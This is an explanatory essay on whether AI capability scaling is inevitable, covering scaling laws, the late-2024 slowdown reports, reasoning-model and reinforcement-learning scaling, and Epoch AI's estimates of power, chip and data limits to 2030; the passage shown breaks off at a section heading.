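# Whether AI capability scaling is inevitable, and how to prepare for AI risks under either answer

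## What scaling means, and three senses of "inevitable"

AI scaling is the practice of making AI models more capable by building them with more computing power, data and money. Companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes that spending as a bet that computing power will continue to matter. Some people who expect the bet to succeed call further scaling inevitable. Others think the gains will run out, and still others want companies or governments to stop scaling. The disagreement matters for policy because governments may prepare differently depending on whether they expect AI to keep improving quickly or to level off.

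### Compute and where it goes

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token: two to run the token through the model and four to work out how each parameter should change. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025.

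Training starts with pre-training. The model predicts what comes next in an enormous amount of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts problems, such as maths questions or programming tasks, and the training process rewards successful answers so that similar ones become more likely.

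Running a finished model also takes compute, called inference compute. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering uses more of it and often does better on hard maths and science. So a developer can improve results after training by letting the model work for longer.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If a new method matches last year's best model with a quarter of the compute, efficiency has risen fourfold. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that efficiency has grown by a factor of two to six each year.

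### The scaling law

Pre-training has a convenient score, the loss. It is high when the model gave the true next token a low probability and low when the model gave it a high one, averaged over a lot of text. (Formally, it is the average of minus the natural logarithm of that probability.) A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from compute, and its usual form is:

L = L0 + a·C^(-b)

L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are positive constants that researchers estimate from many smaller runs. L0 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. Language is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would often guess the next word wrong. The rest of the loss, a·C^(-b), is the reducible error. It follows a power law, which means that multiplying C by ten always multiplies the reducible error by the same factor, 10^(-b).

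Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, made the pattern famous. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along smooth power laws as they added parameters, data or compute, in some cases over a ten-million-fold range. The shape of the network barely mattered. Their formula had no L0, although they noted that the curve must flatten eventually. Its exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowered the whole loss by about 11%. They recommended using ten times the compute to train a model about five times larger on only twice the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects that advice with the building of very large models such as OpenAI's GPT-3.

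The advice turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement to Kaplan's team using the same schedule for how fast the parameters change in every run, which made training on less data look worse than it was. To test their conclusion, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on exam-style questions in 57 subjects and Gopher scored 60.0%, a clear example of algorithmic efficiency because both models used the same compute.

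Even this second "law" needed repair. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from a published chart and found that one of Hoffmann's three estimates was off, because the fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected constants make a good worked example. They put L0 at about 1.82 and imply a b of about 0.18, provided the developer divides the compute sensibly between model size and data. Since 10^(-0.18) is roughly 0.66, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the reducible error. Starting from Chinchilla's compute, the arithmetic runs like this:

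| Compute (FLOP) | Reducible error | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76 × 10^23 | 0.157 | 1.974 | – |
| 5.76 × 10^24 | 0.104 | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 5.76 × 10^25 | 0.069 | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 5.76 × 10^26 | 0.046 | 1.863 | 0.023 |

The fraction stays the same while the gain shrinks. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.053. To get another 0.053 the developer needs about 53 times more compute, and a further gain of that size isn't available at any price, because too little reducible error remains. (The lower rows lie far beyond the runs behind the fit, so they illustrate the formula and shouldn't pass for a forecast.)

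The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people have interpreted these curves too optimistically. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. That figure matches Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 and treats the whole loss as error. On the corrected Hoffmann fit, halving only the reducible part takes about 50 times the compute. The two figures measure different things, so they don't conflict, and both imply that compute requirements rise steeply. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord adds that the usual charts are deceptive because the loss appears to fall steadily without diminishing returns. The charts have logarithmic axes, on which a thousandfold increase takes up little space.

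Progress has kept up mostly because the inputs have grown exponentially too. Bengio and colleagues report that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, or tenfold about every 17 months. Under a power law, each tenfold increase cuts the reducible error by the same percentage. If compute grows more slowly, loss also falls more slowly, unless better methods make up the difference.

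Reinforcement learning seems to follow another kind of curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that an S-shaped curve fit the share of problems solved more closely than a power law. On an S-shaped curve, gains are slow at first, then fast, then level off at a ceiling. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the ceiling usually appears only late in training, beyond what most teams can afford. Before that, each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same number of percentage points. A team on the steep part of the curve can't easily tell from its own results how much improvement remains.

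### Why a lower loss doesn't tell us which abilities will appear

A loss of 1.974 means that the model gives the true next token a probability of about 14%, as a geometric average. At the floor of 1.82, the probability would be about 16%, so on this fit no amount of additional compute could add more than about two percentage points. That gain might still matter a great deal. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that small reductions in loss near the floor could greatly improve quality, and warned that smooth progress in loss may hide sudden changes in what a model can do.

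This can happen when a task has ten steps that all have to be right. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it finishes about 11% of such tasks. At 90% it finishes 35%, and at 98% it finishes 82%, so steady improvement on the steps looks like a leap on the task. A smoother measure removes some of these leaps, though *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work showing that it doesn't remove all of them.

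Attempts to predict the performance of larger models from smaller ones have had mixed results. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used a thousand to ten thousand times less compute. It also predicted the model's success on some programming problems. But earlier models had got worse at a task called Hindsight Neglect as they grew, while GPT-4 did well on it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

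*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, it jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. The result covers one set of models and tasks, and Lourie and colleagues allow that better techniques may overcome the problem. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) similarly reports that accuracy often follows compute in controlled experiments, but that realistic conditions frequently break the pattern.

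The loss is still informative. *Small-Scale Experiments* also reports that models with the same loss end up with the same capabilities if they had the same pre-training data. But nobody can predict those capabilities from the loss, and the capabilities are what matter to an employer or to someone worried about cyberattacks.

Researchers therefore measure capability directly as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Combining many tests evens out jumps on single tasks, so the score doesn't show them. Another measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. A model with an 80% time horizon of 30 minutes succeeds four times in five on tasks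 that take a skilled person half an hour. The same model has a longer horizon at a 50% success rate than at 80%.

### Input scaling and capability scaling

"Scaling" can mean two things. Input scaling is growth in the compute, data and money that go into AI, and capability scaling is growth in what the resulting systems can do. Input scaling is easier to measure. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, for instance, estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Such evidence shows that the industry is still buying, but not how capable the resulting systems will be.

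Capability can also rise without a larger training run. Bengio and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its GPT-4.5, yet did better on a range of benchmarks. Claims that scaling has stalled, such as those of late 2024, may be about pre-training alone, while capability keeps rising through reinforcement learning, inference compute or better algorithms. A disappointing training run does not by itself establish a plateau, meaning a lasting end or near end to gains in frontier capability.

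### Three claims inside "inevitable"

People who call continued scaling inevitable may mean that it is feasible, that it is likely, or that nobody could stop it.

Feasibility depends on physical and technical limits, namely whether there are enough chips, electricity and data for larger training runs, and whether larger runs would still produce better models. Engineering studies provide evidence on the first question, and scaling curves and benchmarks provide evidence on the second. Bengio and colleagues judge that the inputs could keep growing exponentially until around 2030. They are far less sure about capability, and consider a stall, a slowdown, continued rapid progress and an acceleration all plausible by that date.

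Whether scaling is likely depends on what people will choose to do given their incentives, so the relevant evidence is about revenue, investors, and competition between companies and between countries. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute for one frontier training run costs about $500 million, and they expect the next generation to cost $1–10 billion. If customers don't pay enough to justify that spending, companies may cut back sharply, even if there is enough electricity to keep scaling.

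The claim that nobody could stop scaling is about who has the power to stop it. To test it, you would want to know who controls the chips and data centres, whether those people could agree to stop and check that others had stopped too, and how earlier attempts at restraint went. You can't learn any of this from forecasts of electricity supply or revenue.

Suppose a company has the chips, power and money for a training run a hundred times larger than its last one, and good forecasters give a 95% chance that the run will start next year. Scaling is then both feasible and likely. But the company's directors could still cancel the run, as could a government with the legal authority to do so. A 95% chance that they will let the run start doesn't mean they are unable to stop it. The forecasters also had to guess whether anyone would intervene, so using their forecast to prove that intervening is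 pointless would be circular.

The best argument for the stronger claim is that if one company or country stops, its rivals may carry on. Each might prefer a joint halt but keep building because it doesn't trust the others to stop. This is a serious coordination problem, but whether agreements, inspections or laws could solve it is an empirical question. The scope and length of a stop also matter. If a single company pauses for two weeks, that shows a pause is possible, but not that the whole industry could stay stopped for ten years.

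### The cost of acting too early or too late

Policymakers have to decide before these questions have answers. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because AI systems change quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work and delay useful applications in medicine or research. If capability then levels off, it will have taken those risks to guard against systems that never arrived. But if a government waits for conclusive evidence, that evidence may come from the very harm it wanted to prevent.

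These mistakes aren't equally easy to correct. A legislature can repeal a needless law, although that may take years and the lost benefits don't come back. Nobody can undo deaths from an engineered disease, or recall a model's parameters once thousands of strangers have downloaded them. That is a reason to take some precautions before the evidence is complete. How much precaution it justifies depends on the decision rule. Arguments from irreversible harm also need some limit, because an advocate could otherwise defend almost any burdensome measure by pointing to a terrible enough possibility.

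## The slowdown reported in late 2024 and what followed

The best-known claim that scaling had run out dates from November 2024, when three news organisations reported within days of each other that leading AI companies were getting less than they had hoped from their biggest new models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of scaling, told one of them, Reuters, that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. AI models have improved a great deal since then, partly because companies found other ways to use compute. People still argue about whether this improvement proved him wrong.

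### The Orion reports

The Information broke the story, which concerned Orion, OpenAI's internal name for the model it was building to follow GPT-4. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, Orion was better at language but not consistently better at programming, and it improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI researchers partly blamed a shortage of good training data. The company had filled some of the gap with text from its own older models, and one employee worried that Orion would end up resembling them.

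Bloomberg's report, which NDTV carried as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, extended the story to three companies. Two people told Bloomberg that Orion had missed OpenAI's targets, and three said that an upcoming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of expectations. Another source said Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than the older version, but by less than expected given its size and cost.

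The evidence for a slowdown came from a handful of unnamed insiders who compared unreleased models with their employers' hopes. None of the reports included a loss curve that outsiders could check against a scaling law. A model can reach exactly the predicted loss and still disappoint the people who paid for it. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Time that people at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AI that could already write a PhD thesis.

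A model usually improves fastest early in training, so a much larger model that was exactly on trend could pass its predecessor well before the end of its run. This weakens the inference in Dataconomy's *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges* (2024), which repeated a claim that Orion had matched GPT-4 after 20% of its training and inferred that the other 80% wouldn't add much.

Sutskever spoke on the record to Hu and Tong (2024) for *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, but he gave no figures either. That December, he told the NeurIPS conference that pre-training as people knew it "will unquestionably end" (Dastin, 2024). He argued that compute keeps growing while the supply of data doesn't, because "we have but one internet" (quoted in The Decoder). This differs from his November claim, since an input may run out in future even if adding more of it still improves models now.

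Everyone quoted had a stake in whether scaling was slowing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "there is no wall", and Anthropic told Time that it had seen no deviation from scaling laws. Both companies needed investors to believe that scaling still worked. Sutskever had left OpenAI and founded a company with much less computing power, so he stood to gain if scale stopped mattering. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had predicted a wall since 2022, told Time that "it seems like we are stuck".

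Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who had long warned about obstacles to scaling, were more cautious than Marcus. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, which they wrote with Ströbl, called it premature to pronounce model scaling dead. They thought the easy phase had ended with GPT-4, because models of that class had already used most of the readily available data. Going further would take new ideas, such as training on video itself instead of transcripts, and nobody outside the companies knew how many had failed. A company might also have held back a larger model because of engineering problems, such as difficulty spreading one training run over several data centres.

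### Reasoning models

OpenAI had already released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Such models learn to reason at length before answering, through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, for example, the model makes 16 attempts at each maths problem. If four are right, and a right answer scores one point and a wrong one scores none, the average is 0.25. Each right attempt is then 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely. Nobody has to write out solutions, so the method still works where human-written data is scarce, provided a computer can mark the answers.

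This gave companies two new ways to use compute: running more reinforcement learning during training, and letting the finished model reason for longer. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, said in the Reuters report that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds helped as much as making it 100,000 times bigger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is a narrow game, though, so there is no reason to expect the same ratio for language models.

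Reinforcement learning also took little compute at first. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used only 3.75% as much compute on it for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, as on pre-training. OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, and could do so without a large increase in total training compute.

### What happened to the big models

In February 2025 Altman said that OpenAI would release Orion under the name GPT-4.5. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists the model's prices as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for the earlier GPT-4o. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, and called this "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

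Yet GPT-4.5 may have been about as good as the scaling trend implied. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow tested this with eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta had released them all within eight months, so differences in method should have mattered little. Extrapolating from their benchmark scores, and assuming that GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, tmychow found GPT-4.5 on the trend or slightly above it. The comparison uses a trend from Meta's models to judge an OpenAI model, so it can't settle the matter. But it suggests that pre-training was still producing roughly the gains it always had, although its cost no longer looked attractive compared with that of reasoning.

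GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times more training compute than the last, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the choice with a simplified example, in which a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on everything after it. With the new reasoning techniques, the developer could reach the same performance with only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million afterwards. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark. It also excludes the experiments needed to develop the techniques, and Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably used more compute than GPT-4.5 when those are included.

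According to Epoch, OpenAI didn't have time to apply the same techniques to GPT-4.5 itself. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of trial and error, which is slower on a big model, and Anthropic was beating OpenAI at coding. Epoch expected the dip to be temporary and forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### Ord's argument about the new inputs

Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an October 2025 essay, that reasoning is a poor replacement for pre-training. He starts with two OpenAI charts of o1's scores on AIME, a maths competition. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while multiplying reinforcement learning compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Reinforcement learning therefore needed about twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain, or a 10,000-fold increase to go from 20% to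 80%. A later chart for o3 showed roughly the same rate, with a 10,000-fold increase raising the score from 26% to 88%.

Ord then converts this into generations of GPT. According to two earlier estimates, 1,000 times more inference compute improves a model about as much as 100 times more training compute, which is one generation. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so a one-generation improvement would take six instead of three, or about 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

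Ord attributes the impressive results so far to reinforcement learning's low starting cost. If it costs 1% as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. If the two cost the same, the same increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pre-training, or 5.5-fold. Judging by a chart from xAI, its Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. Ord concluded that companies might get one more cheap jump beyond GPT-5, and would then have to rely on longer reasoning, which costs money every time somebody uses the model.

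Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the data are too thin to support such a precise conclusion. OpenAI had removed the compute figures from the o1 charts, so Ord estimated the slopes by eye from a few points. Better methods can also change the slope. In the study with the 16 attempts, the best recipe, called ScaleRL, improved more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as a common alternative. If frontier companies doubled their slope, Ord's 10,000 would fall to 100 and his million to 1,000. However, a thousandfold increase would still be very expensive, and the ScaleRL experiments were much smaller than o1 or o3.

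Epoch agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer reasoning useful, but disputes that the cost will last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch loosely estimates that the price of a fixed level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year, though small models that imitate larger ones may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

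Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that models use more compute partly because they now complete larger tasks. A model that completes a week-long project should cost more than one that fixes a single function, just as a person would. So a rising cost per task doesn't by itself mean companies are paying more for the same work.

### How reinforcement learning scales

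ScaleRL is the best evidence that companies can plan around reinforcement learning at all. The study used more than 400,000 hours of chip time and fitted this curve to the share of held-out problems that a model solved:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the share of problems the model solves at the start, A is the ceiling on that share, C is the compute spent, Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. A hypothetical model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60%, a Cmid of 10,000 hours and a B of 1, would solve about 24% of the problems after 1,000 hours, 40% after 10,000, 56% after 100,000 and just under 60% after a million. Each tenfold increase between 1,000 and 100,000 hours adds about 16 points, but the next adds only about three.

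The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run and correctly predicted the results up to 100,000 hours. That doesn't show the curve could predict a run a thousand times larger. The ceiling also depended on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. So a company that hits a ceiling may have reached the limit of its training method rather than the limit of reinforcement learning as a whole.

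Later work also found regularities, with limits. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning is harder to study than pre-training because the model produces its own training data, so results depend on its existing ability and the problems it is given. Even so, stable training recipes followed predictable rules. For example, with more compute, it was worth making more attempts per problem, up to a point. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that fitted curves predict later results well for some tasks and training mixtures and less well for others.

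That paper also examined whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new or only makes them better at using what they already have. After training on 48,000 maths problems, models most often did better on the first try but solved fewer problems when allowed 1,024 tries. One model's average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, on a task called BoxNet, where the original model rarely succeeded, the share solved rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first try and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 tries. So reinforcement learning sometimes, but not always, widens the range of problems a model can solve.

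If reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing abilities, pre-training still matters, and two results suggest that it does. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that a larger model in the ScaleRL study needed only a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to match a smaller one. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a joint law for pre-training and reinforcement learning and used it to find the best way to split a compute budget between them. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one, which leaves most of the compute for pre-training. Those models are tiny by current standards, so the percentages may not hold for larger ones.

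The evidence on pre-training for the largest models of 2026 is indirect. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, observes that Anthropic's Mythos costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor and guesses that it is about five times larger. He thinks an unusually large increase in training compute may be one reason Mythos was ahead of trend on long programming tasks. If so, making models bigger still improves them. But Anthropic could have set a high price for other reasons, and we can't tell from the price how much of the improvement came from pre-training and how much from later training.

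### Epoch's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, asked whether overall progress had sped up, whatever the cause. It used four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- the time horizon at 50% success, on a logarithmic scale
- an index of several maths benchmarks
- an index from WeirdML V2, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

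Epoch fitted eight curves to each. The simplest was a single straight line, for a constant rate of progress. Two others allowed the rate to change, one with a break placed to fit the data and one with separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five bent upwards by varying amounts, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

A flexible curve can fit past scores well just because it is flexible, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted the scores of later models. For the ECI, it fitted every curve to data up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the scores that followed. Then it added the next model to the data and repeated the process. It compared the curves mainly by their typical error over the following six months. Epoch also removed observations to see whether a different curve would perform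 best.

On the first three measures, the separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several upward-bending curves also predicted well, so Epoch doesn't claim to know the exact growth rate. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. That may be because companies hadn't trained their models for such restricted conditions, or because the data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which would have made a change hard to detect.

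The three measures that sped up focus heavily on maths and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. The test also doesn't show which change caused the speedup, because longer reasoning, more inference compute and more reinforcement learning all arrived within a few months.

The ECI covers the longest period. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year. (GPT-5 scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024.) April 2024 is five months before the o1 preview, so either the date is imprecise or something besides reasoning started the speed-up. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's page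 on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, lists a score of 167. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, with no sign of the slowdown Ord expected. His estimate of how much compute the gains require could still be right, because the ECI doesn't record how much compute a company used to get a score.

### Whether scaling survived or changed its meaning

Marcus's claim that AI was stuck has not held up, but the narrower criticism of pre-training has fared better. The practice of using 100 times more training compute for each generation stopped at GPT-4. OpenAI then trained a model with a tenfold increase, but soon outdid it with a smaller one. Sutskever has not changed his view either. In The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, from November 2025, he says the field has moved from an age of scaling to an "age of research".

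His critics can reply that scaling continued with different inputs, but that broadens the meaning of "scaling". Bloomberg described the industry in 2024 as believing that more computing power, more data and larger models would inevitably bring greater leaps. By that definition, GPT-5 is evidence against scaling, since OpenAI got a better model from a smaller training run. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* compares pre-training to the combustion engine, whose improvement slowed just as hybrid and electric cars were arriving. Cars kept getting cleaner, but the people who said combustion engines were running out of improvements were partly right.

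The wider definition was more than an excuse made up after the bad news, however. The o1 preview came out two months before the Orion reports, and Epoch had written about trading training compute for inference compute in July 2023. The new curves also gave testable predictions, such as ScaleRL's forecast of the second half of its own training run.

But the wider claim is harder to test and has less evidence behind it. As Narayanan and colleagues point out, the appeal of model scaling was that developers only had to make everything bigger, whereas somebody had to invent a way to train models to reason. If "scaling will continue" now means that companies will keep finding something worth spending compute on, the claim can't be refuted by a single disappointing model or established by a single scaling law. The forecast then depends partly on future inventions, and one timely invention in 2024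 is much weaker evidence that another will follow than a power law that held over a ten-million-fold range is that the trend will continue.

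## Epoch AI's study of whether training can keep growing to 2030

In August 2024, three months before the Orion reports, Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a study of how large a training run the world could physically support by the end of the decade. The largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. Six more years of growth at that pace would bring the largest runs to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 4,000 times more. Epoch concluded that a run of this size would probably be feasible. It would be about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, which was about 10,000 times larger than GPT-2's.

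Epoch estimated a separate ceiling for each of four things that might limit growth: electric power, chip production, data, and the delays that build up as chips pass results to each other. Where it was unsure of a number, it used a range and ran the calculation many times with values from that range. The ceilings below are 80% ranges.

| Constraint | Largest possible run by 2030 (FLOP) | Main assumption |
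|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | Supply grows no faster than utilities and analysts forecast |
| Chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | Chip output grows 30–100% a year |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | Images and video can stand in for text |
| Delay between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 | Developers can process more data at once as models grow |

The target of 2 × 10^29 falls inside the first three ranges, so any of those constraints could keep training from reaching it. At the bottom of the power range, for instance, the largest run would reach only a tenth of the target. Epoch expected power to run short first, then chips.

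### Electric power

The size of a training run depends on how much power the developer can get, how much computation the chips do per watt, and how long the run lasts. Epoch started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading chip. Each H100 needs about 1,700 watts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, so Meta needed about 27 megawatts.

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch expected chips to become four times more efficient by 2030, and a switch to less precise 8-bit arithmetic to double that gain. It also expected developers to train for three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so demand would rise about 200-fold, to roughly 6 gigawatts. All US data centres together were consuming about 20 gigawatts on average.

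Epoch thought a single campus could get between 1 and 5 gigawatts, so a developer would probably have to spread the run over several sites. To estimate how much power one company could gather that way, Epoch started with US data centre capacity of about 40 gigawatts. It assumed 15% growth a year, the rate that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an electricity industry research body, used for a rapid expansion of AI. Capacity would then reach about 90 gigawatts in 2030, with 60 going to other uses and 30 to AI. The best-supplied company might hold a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one run, or about 8 gigawatts.

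This result is very sensitive to the growth rate because the power left for AI is the difference between two large numbers. The same steps leave about 11 gigawatts for AI and 3 for the training run with 10% growth, but about 59 and 15 with 20% growth. Epoch's own range for the training run was 2 to 45 gigawatts.

A training run can be spread across the country without much delay, because distant sites only have to exchange results once per large batch of tokens, when the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel round a fibre loop linking all the main US data-centre regions, and each exchange needs two trips, so a 300-day run has time for about 240 million adjustments. With batches of 60 million tokens, the size people speculate OpenAI used for GPT-4, signal delay would limit the run to about 6 × 10^31 FLOP, far more than the power supply allows.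 Cable capacity is a tighter limit, but Epoch thought companies could afford to lay more fibre.

More spending could also increase the power supply. Epoch estimated that power would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030, and pointed out that the US had added a net 250 gigawatts of gas plants between 2000 and 2010. Grid expansion is harder to speed up. A transmission line takes about ten years to complete, a new power plant waits about five years for a connection, and a transformer can take two years to arrive. Epoch therefore assumed that supply would grow only as forecast.

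### Chip production

About 16 million H100s running at 40% of their top speed could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in six months. Epoch rounded this up to nearly 20 million and assumed that one company could get at most about a fifth of the world's supply. The industry would then need to produce about 100 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures newer chips by the number of H100s with the same computing power. Forecasters expected Nvidia to ship at most 2 million H100s in 2024.

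An AI chip combines a processor, cut from a silicon wafer, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supply it with data. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the processors and joins them to the memory in a step called advanced packaging. Packaging and memory limited the supply of chips more than silicon did. Packaging plants need complex equipment and specially trained staff, and memory makers had nearly sold out of HBM until 2026, while 2 million H100s would take only about 5% of the output of the relevant TSMC process.

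Epoch based its forecast on the expected growth of those two steps. TSMC intended to expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026, and one analyst firm expected HBM output to grow by 45% a year. Epoch projected that chip production would grow by 30–100% a year, and assumed that each chip would also get faster. It then allowed for competition between companies and for the chips they would need to serve customers. Its central estimate was enough hardware for a training run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP, more than four times the target.

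The range is wide because differences in annual growth compound. Over six years, output grows about 5-fold at 30% a year and 64-fold at 100%.

### Data

Hoffmann's team recommended about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. Since training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, a run on D tokens uses 6 × (D/20) × D, or 0.3·D², FLOP. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP therefore needs roughly 820 trillion tokens, and the largest known datasets had about 15 trillion.

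Epoch estimated that the searchable web held about 500 trillion tokens of unique text. Under the formula, a training run on all of this text would use about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, less than half the target. To train larger models on human-made data, developers would have to use images, audio and video.

Estimates of how much images and video would add are largely guesses. The internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. If each image or second of video is equivalent to 22 tokens of text, they add about 400 trillion tokens and nearly double the supply. The figure of 22 comes from one particularly efficient image encoding, and Epoch considered anything from 2 to 290 possible. Developers also discard low-quality data and can train on the rest several times. Accounting for all of this, Epoch estimated the total supply at 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, a fiftyfold range.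 It also warned that images and video might do little to improve a model's reasoning.

Epoch left out synthetic data, which AI models generate themselves. A developer can have a model write many solutions to a programming problem and keep the ones that pass a test, much as in the reinforcement learning described earlier. Epoch guessed that training mainly on synthetic data might double the total compute needed for a model. Synthetic data had given promising results in maths and programming, but nobody had shown that it worked for pre-training a frontier model. Models that train too heavily on AI output may also get worse.

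### The delay between chips

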